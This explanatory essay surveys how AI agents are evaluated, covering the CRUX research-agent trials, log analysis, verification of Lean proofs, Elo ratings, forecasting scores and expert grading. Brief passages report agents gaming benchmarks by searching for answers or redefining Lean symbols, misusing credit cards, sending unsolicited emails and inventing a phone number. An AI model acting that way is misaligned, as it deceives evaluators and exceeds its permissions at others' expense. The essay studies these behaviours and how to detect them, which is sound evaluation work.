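For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model fees, a separate budget for graphics processors, and web access. It again ran in OpenClaw and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could also have a subagent and three outside AI tools review its drafts.

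The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Both graders criticized the choice of experiments and the dense writing. The alarm agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Its AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

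The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders thought the agents' starting ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones. The personality agent's grader was interested in its finding that training a model narrowly on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

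Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the logs.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data |
| Little creativity after a setback | They answered criticism by adding caveats and making narrower claims |
| Not starting again | The alarm agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours left |
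| Poor sense of time and money | Both runs ended with less than half of the model fees spent |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers went over the nine-page limit |

The failures made one another worse. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas too early left it with its weakest ones. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

More criticism would probably not have helped. The subagent never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But its last review of the personality paper listed 20 weaknesses, compared with seven from the human grader, and the agent gave the serious ones no more weight than the minor ones. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell from this experiment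 whether the subagent recognizes good research or rejects everything. Having it review strong human papers would help settle that.

The researchers repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Like Claude, it ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and it found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. A bug in OpenClaw had forced 14 restarts in the first alarm run and five in the personality run, and each restart erased part of the agent's working context. This could explain some of the forgotten instructions, but not the similar failures in Codex.

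Before seeing any results, twelve colleagues wrote down what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who described likely failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. Seven expected cherry-picked results, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. Without the written predictions, the outcome might have seemed obvious afterwards.

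The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They are also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Because of these possible biases, the team published the reviews, logs and other records for outsiders to check. The study also compares six days of an agent's work with a standard that the original authors took months to reach. A stronger design would give a human researcher the same question and the same six days, then have the graders judge both papers without knowing which was which.

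The result also dates from July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

### Saying in advance what the test is for

People who agree about what an agent did can still disagree about how impressive it was. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. According to the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests.

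The compiler also had serious weaknesses. The programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug often broke something else. Users also complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", the first program most beginners write, according to the essay version of the paper.

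Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product worse than a competent compiler engineer would make. Both reactions were reasonable, because the project had not clearly stated what it was measuring. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can make software fit for general use. Saying so before the run would have prevented much of the argument.

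Project Vend shows that the target of an evaluation should include the conditions of use. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real stock, customers and money. The agent made heavy losses because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models, the shop made a weekly profit, but *Wall Street Journal* staff manipulated the agent into giving its stock away. The second agent would pass a test of making a profit from ordinary customers, but not one of running a shop unsupervised when customers try to cheat it. Andon Labs has since put another Claude agent in charge of a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease.

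### Reading the logs

If the CRUX team had recorded only whether the app appeared in the store, nobody would have learned about the invented phone number. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need logs to tell whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to practical use, and whether the system did anything dangerous along the way. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, and AI-assisted log reading found some that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task and others that misused credit cards when booking flights.

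Logs can also show that a system is better than its score. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often. AI judges compared the logs with the official answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

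The researchers scored 13 models by the share of tasks each solved on all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full set of 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left after the faulty ones were removed. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the models had reliably solved almost none of the removed tasks. Removing tasks that models fail raises the score whether or not the tasks are faulty, so someone has to confirm that they are.

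Evaluators should begin by reading some logs themselves, according to Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They recommend a mixture of short and long runs, successes and failures, and cases that barely passed. Some runs deserve special attention:

- runs that reached a limit on time or text, or met errors in their tools, because the setup may have caused the failure
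- surprisingly quick successes, which may have used a shortcut
- runs by a system that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones

The logs of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so people can rarely read all of them. At about 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it misses things. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and in some logs they refused steps that they called too dangerous. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways.

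A language model acting as a judge can recognize more varied wording, but it makes mistakes, and these matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,000 logs contain cheating. A judge that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest logs would flag about 59 logs, only nine of which contain cheating. The evaluator can read all 59 and discard the false alarms, but can find the tenth case only by reading unflagged logs too. To estimate how often the judge is wrong, the evaluator compares its labels with those of human readers on logs that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

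The judge also needs the agent's full instructions to tell whether the agent broke a rule, and the result of each run to tell whether cheating raised the score. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it did little to raise the score.

In a live setting, mistakes affect real people, so reading logs after the run may be too late. In AI Village, a project that gives groups of agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second AI system watch the one being tested and flag problems as they happen.

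### Recording human help

Benchmarks usually forbid help during a run, while open-world evaluations allow it so that a side problem doesn't end the test. Evaluators should decide beforehand which kinds of help to allow. Each time they help, they should record when and why, exactly what they said or did, and what the agent did next. They should also record whether the agent was at fault and why, because readers may disagree. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, blamed OpenClaw's crash on the infrastructure but acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

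The same kind of help can matter more in one case than in another. Restarting a crashed program gives the agent no new information, but suggesting that it reuse its old login details points towards a solution.

People stepped in three times in the research experiment, to work around the bug in OpenClaw, give the agents an extra 24 hours, and ask for a more readable rewrite. The extra time and the rewrite could have improved what the graders were judging. The graders rejected the papers even with this help, which makes the failure more convincing. If they had accepted the papers, it would have been harder to tell how much credit the agents deserved.

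### What one success or failure is worth

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a single documented success can be an early warning, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common. But one success is weak evidence of reliability. If a system passes its only attempt, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 5%, since a system with that rate would pass one attempt in twenty.

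At $25 an attempt, a 5% success rate would mean about $500 for each published app. Some spammers might pay that, so Apple has good reason to prepare. A company that needs one app by a certain date could not rely on such a system. Occasional successes are therefore a good reason for an early warning when the danger comes from people who can afford many failed attempts, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

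A success is weaker evidence when many teams try a task and only those that succeed publish. If 50 teams each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. The success still shows that the task is possible, but readers can't use it to estimate how often an agent would succeed. Announcing a test in advance and reporting every run would solve this.

Single runs are also a poor way to rank systems. Suppose system A succeeds 70% of the time and system B 50%. If each gets one attempt, A will beat B only 35% of the time, B will beat A 15% of the time, and they will tie the other half. Comparing results from different years is harder still, because Apple may change its rules and later agents may find the published logs of earlier ones on the web. More runs would help, but expert grading is slow. Each research paper took days to review, which is why the CRUX team studied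 only two.

A single failure is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, and two failures in two independent attempts with any rate up to 78%. Evaluators therefore learn most from a failure by finding its cause in the logs. The app agent lost track of its login details and recovered after a hint, which shows a weakness in its memory but is little evidence against its ability to publish apps. The research agents' failure is more informative because Claude had working equipment and unspent money, and a different model in a different harness made many of the same mistakes.

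That is good evidence that these agents could not take over a research project in mid-2026 with general-purpose harnesses. A better harness might have corrected some of the mistakes, so the result doesn't show the most the agents could have done. An evaluator could test this by changing one thing at a time, such as making the agent start again from a new idea after three rejections, and then asking the same graders whether the paper had improved.

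## Testing abilities beyond those of the examiners

The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. An evaluator testing whether a system can do what no expert can has no such graders and no answer key. But some answers that are very hard to find are easy to check, and the evaluator can judge others by having systems compete or by waiting to see whether a predicted event happens.

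Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

### Problems that nobody has solved

According to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another can always be reversed if a certain determinant calculated from them is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To check it, one only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

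Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark made of such problems. Each problem has a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on related problems with known solutions. Mathematicians also rated each problem's importance in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", so nobody can later dismiss a problem as minor because an AI solved it.

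A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. The benchmark therefore favours problems that ask for a construction, and some of those may have no solution. Epoch AI guesses that 10 to 40% have none. Understanding AI reported in August 2026 that AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. If Epoch AI's guess is right, those three make up 7 to 10% of the solvable problems. A problem also stops being a useful test once its solution is published, because later models can read it.

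A fixed list of problems at least shows how often systems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. Announcements also tend to leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Their benchmark gives every model the same 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with $300 to spend on each problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none.

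Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 problems, so its full solutions would be about 6% of the problems tried. That rate is hard to compare with the rate on the 68 problems, because Bloom chose those for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August. As AI solves the easier problems on any list, the remaining ones are harder on average, so a steady success rate can hide improvement.

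A problem may also be listed as open only because nobody has searched the literature. On the list of Erdős problems, 111 entries changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of them years earlier. A model might have read the solution. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts solutions to problems on lists that existed beforehand, such as Hilbert's problems, and calls even this a crude measure.

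### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that their authors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran the systems for up to 24 hours without human help. About 30 expert referees, at least two per solution, then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

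Together, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. A new approach to a problem about randomly changing systems impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The organizers had tried all ten problems on several models beforehand, and those models had failed, so the set was probably harder than a random sample of short research problems.

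The systems often explained routine steps in detail but the hardest ones only briefly. Some systems cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Several solutions to one problem contained wording and labels from an earlier, uncited paper by the problem's author.

This design guards against memorized answers and guarantees that each problem has a solution. But it can't test abilities far beyond those of the examiners, because someone must first solve every problem.

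### Proofs that a program checks

A proof assistant such as Lean can check an argument as well as an object. The proof is written as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The examiner doesn't have to follow the proof, so the proof's difficulty no longer limits the test.

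The examiner still has to know what the code proves. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. A theorem restricted to values of n that are at least 3 and at most 2 would cover no values, and Lean would accept a proof that shows nothing.

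The code may also prove less than the paper. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a further problem that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof, so checking the Lean proof did not check the written one.

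### How volunteers checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeros of a function encoding the prime numbers all lie on a single line, apart from those already understood. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The table gives volunteers' answers, as reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

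| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the mathematical one? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Could a bug have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

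The third check guards against redefined symbols, the trick that DeepMind's agents discovered. The fourth matters because Lean has had a bug that let it accept false proofs, and a system trained to satisfy Lean might find another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

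In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running a separate check on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Together, these checks leave very little doubt that the proof is correct.

### Who understands a verified proof

None of the checks required anyone to understand the proof, and at first nobody did. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the proof. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it reduced the theorem to thirteen assumptions and did not fully prove any of them.

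The code also doesn't show how the work was divided. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, but he guided it for months. In an article that Torres summarizes, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts this expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. To measure what Claude could do alone, an evaluator would need the full record of the collaboration, including the failed attempts.

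Understanding has practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for all sorts of new work. An evaluator can test for understanding separately, in people or in AI systems. The evaluator might ask which step fails if a particular assumption is removed, or ask for a proof of a simpler case that is short enough for an expert to read. Lean could check some of these answers, but only a reader can judge whether an explanation makes the idea clear.

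### Contests between systems

Two systems can test each other at a level no person reaches, provided that the rules determine who won. Chess players use the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. E is A's expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets how quickly ratings move. Suppose A is rated 1,600, B is rated 1,400, and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.76, so A gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

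The rating scale can continue past the best human player. If the human champion has a rating of 2,800 and a program scores 91% against the champion, the program's rating is about 3,200. A second program that scores 91% against the first gets about 3,600, although no person has played it.

A rating summarizes a system's results, and it can mislead. Suppose A beats B in 76% of games, B beats C in 76%, and C beats A in 76%. If they all play equally often, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even contest between every pair. The results also show only which systems are better than others, so games among them may not expose a blind spot they all share. When the best systems nearly always draw, the ratings can't show how close they are to perfect play.

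Systems can also set problems for each other and supply solutions for a program to check. That rules out impossible problems but not unfair ones. For example, a system could multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask its opponent to find them, a problem that is very hard to solve but takes no insight to set. Some chatbot leaderboards calculate similar ratings from people's votes on pairs of answers. Those ratings measure what voters prefer, so they don't reflect superhuman ability that voters can't recognize.

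### Forecasts of events that have not happened

A forecasting test asks for the probability of future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Nobody has the answers during the test, so neither contamination nor the examiner's ignorance is a problem. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

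The second part of that expression is pure luck, which makes the test slow. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one system always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first system's expected lead is only 0.01 per question, and about 340 independent questions would be needed for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Many real questions are not independent, since one election or recession can settle dozens of them.

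The best possible score is also unclear. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses still scores 0.25, and nobody knows how much of politics or the economy is similarly unpredictable. A forecasting test can show that a system is better than the best human forecasters, but not how much better it could still become.

Researchers can get faster results by asking a system to predict the outcomes of experiments they have finished but not published. Questions about older events give results even faster, but the system may have read what happened.

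### What success in mathematics says about other work

According to djbinder, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was 21%. Systems that were only good at searching for unusual objects would produce mostly counterexamples, so these results are good evidence that AI can also build long arguments.

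They are weaker evidence about work that a program can't check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One likely cause is training, which works best when a program can reward correct answers. Being able to check answers also helps a system while it works on a task. A system that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of solving it within 300 attempts if it can recognize a success. Without a checker, it has to choose among 300 answers, most of them wrong.

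OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, somewhat support the claim. The last column shows the fraction by which Astra narrowed the gap between Sol's score and 100%.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| DeepSWE (software) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
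| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |

Astra improved greatly on two tests that a program can check and only slightly on the two that depend most on judgement. But it also improved only slightly on DeepSWE, even though a program can check software too. The medical gain may look small partly because of the grader. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, an older model, to grade the medical answers, at least for the Claude models in its comparison. If an older model can't recognize why an answer is better, progress will look slower than it is.

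Some of the mathematics also doesn't fit a sharp division between work a program can check and work that takes judgement. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Seeing that a tool from one field suits a problem in another takes judgement, even if a program can check the final proof.

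However, the CRUX research agents were good at engineering and bad at choosing experiments. A gap therefore seems likely, but there is little evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require testing several generations of models with a method of grading open-ended work that doesn't get worse as the models improve. Even within mathematics, Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for measuring whether a system can produce interesting conjectures.

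### Grading what no program can check

When no program can grade the work, a panel of experts usually does. This works best if the experts judge independently, don't know who wrote the work, and have agreed on what each grade means. Two experts can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second expert found 4 of the first's 10 errors, or 40%. If the second expert also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 20, since 8 is 40% of 20. They found 14 between them, so about six remain.

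This estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In work beyond their level, both experts will tend to find the shallow errors and miss the deep ones, so the true number of errors is probably higher. Panels are also slow, and Tao has warned that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

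Another approach is to have systems argue for rival answers or look for flaws in each other's work, so that a person has to judge only the disputed point. If two systems disagree about an argument with 1,000 steps, they can check whether they agree on the first half, then repeat this on the half where the dispute begins. About ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

A flaw can be much easier to confirm than to find. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis without using AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Another mathematician posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

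Comparing arguments fails if the judge can't follow even the disputed step, or if the systems make the same mistake. The more persuasive system may also win with the worse answer. To measure that risk, an evaluator can use questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judges, and check whether the judges are right more often after hearing the debate than before it.

Later outcomes can correct all of these judgements. OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others within days. A trial can test a medical recommendation, and attempts to use a new theory can test it too. But a good business plan may fail through bad luck, and it may take years to learn whether a conjecture was fruitful, by which time the system that proposed it will be out of date.

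### How graders go wrong

A grader who can follow only the first two thirds of an argument will give the same mark to two papers that differ in the last third. Scores bunch together near the limit of the grader's ability, much as they do at the top of a saturated test. The grader may also rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as fluent terminology and careful routine steps. The First Proof solutions had plenty of both, even where the only support for a difficult step was an unjustified appeal to "standard arguments".

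Graders can underrate or overrate unfamiliar work. Experts found some of AlphaGo's winning moves bizarre, and a panel grading those moves before the game ended might have marked them down. A grader who has heard that a system is superhuman can instead mistake a confusing argument for a deep one. Mathematicians also disagree about which results matter, so a low mark for importance may reflect only the grader's taste.

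An evaluator can estimate these errors by mixing work of known quality in with the system's. Some of it should be correct but written in an unfamiliar way, and some should be wrong but written as an expert would write it. Suppose graders reject 30% of the correct work, 90% of the wrong work and 60% of the system's. If they make errors at the same rates on the system's work, the share of it that is wrong is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%. That assumption is hardest to defend when the system's work is more difficult than anything people have done, because no one can supply comparable examples of known quality.
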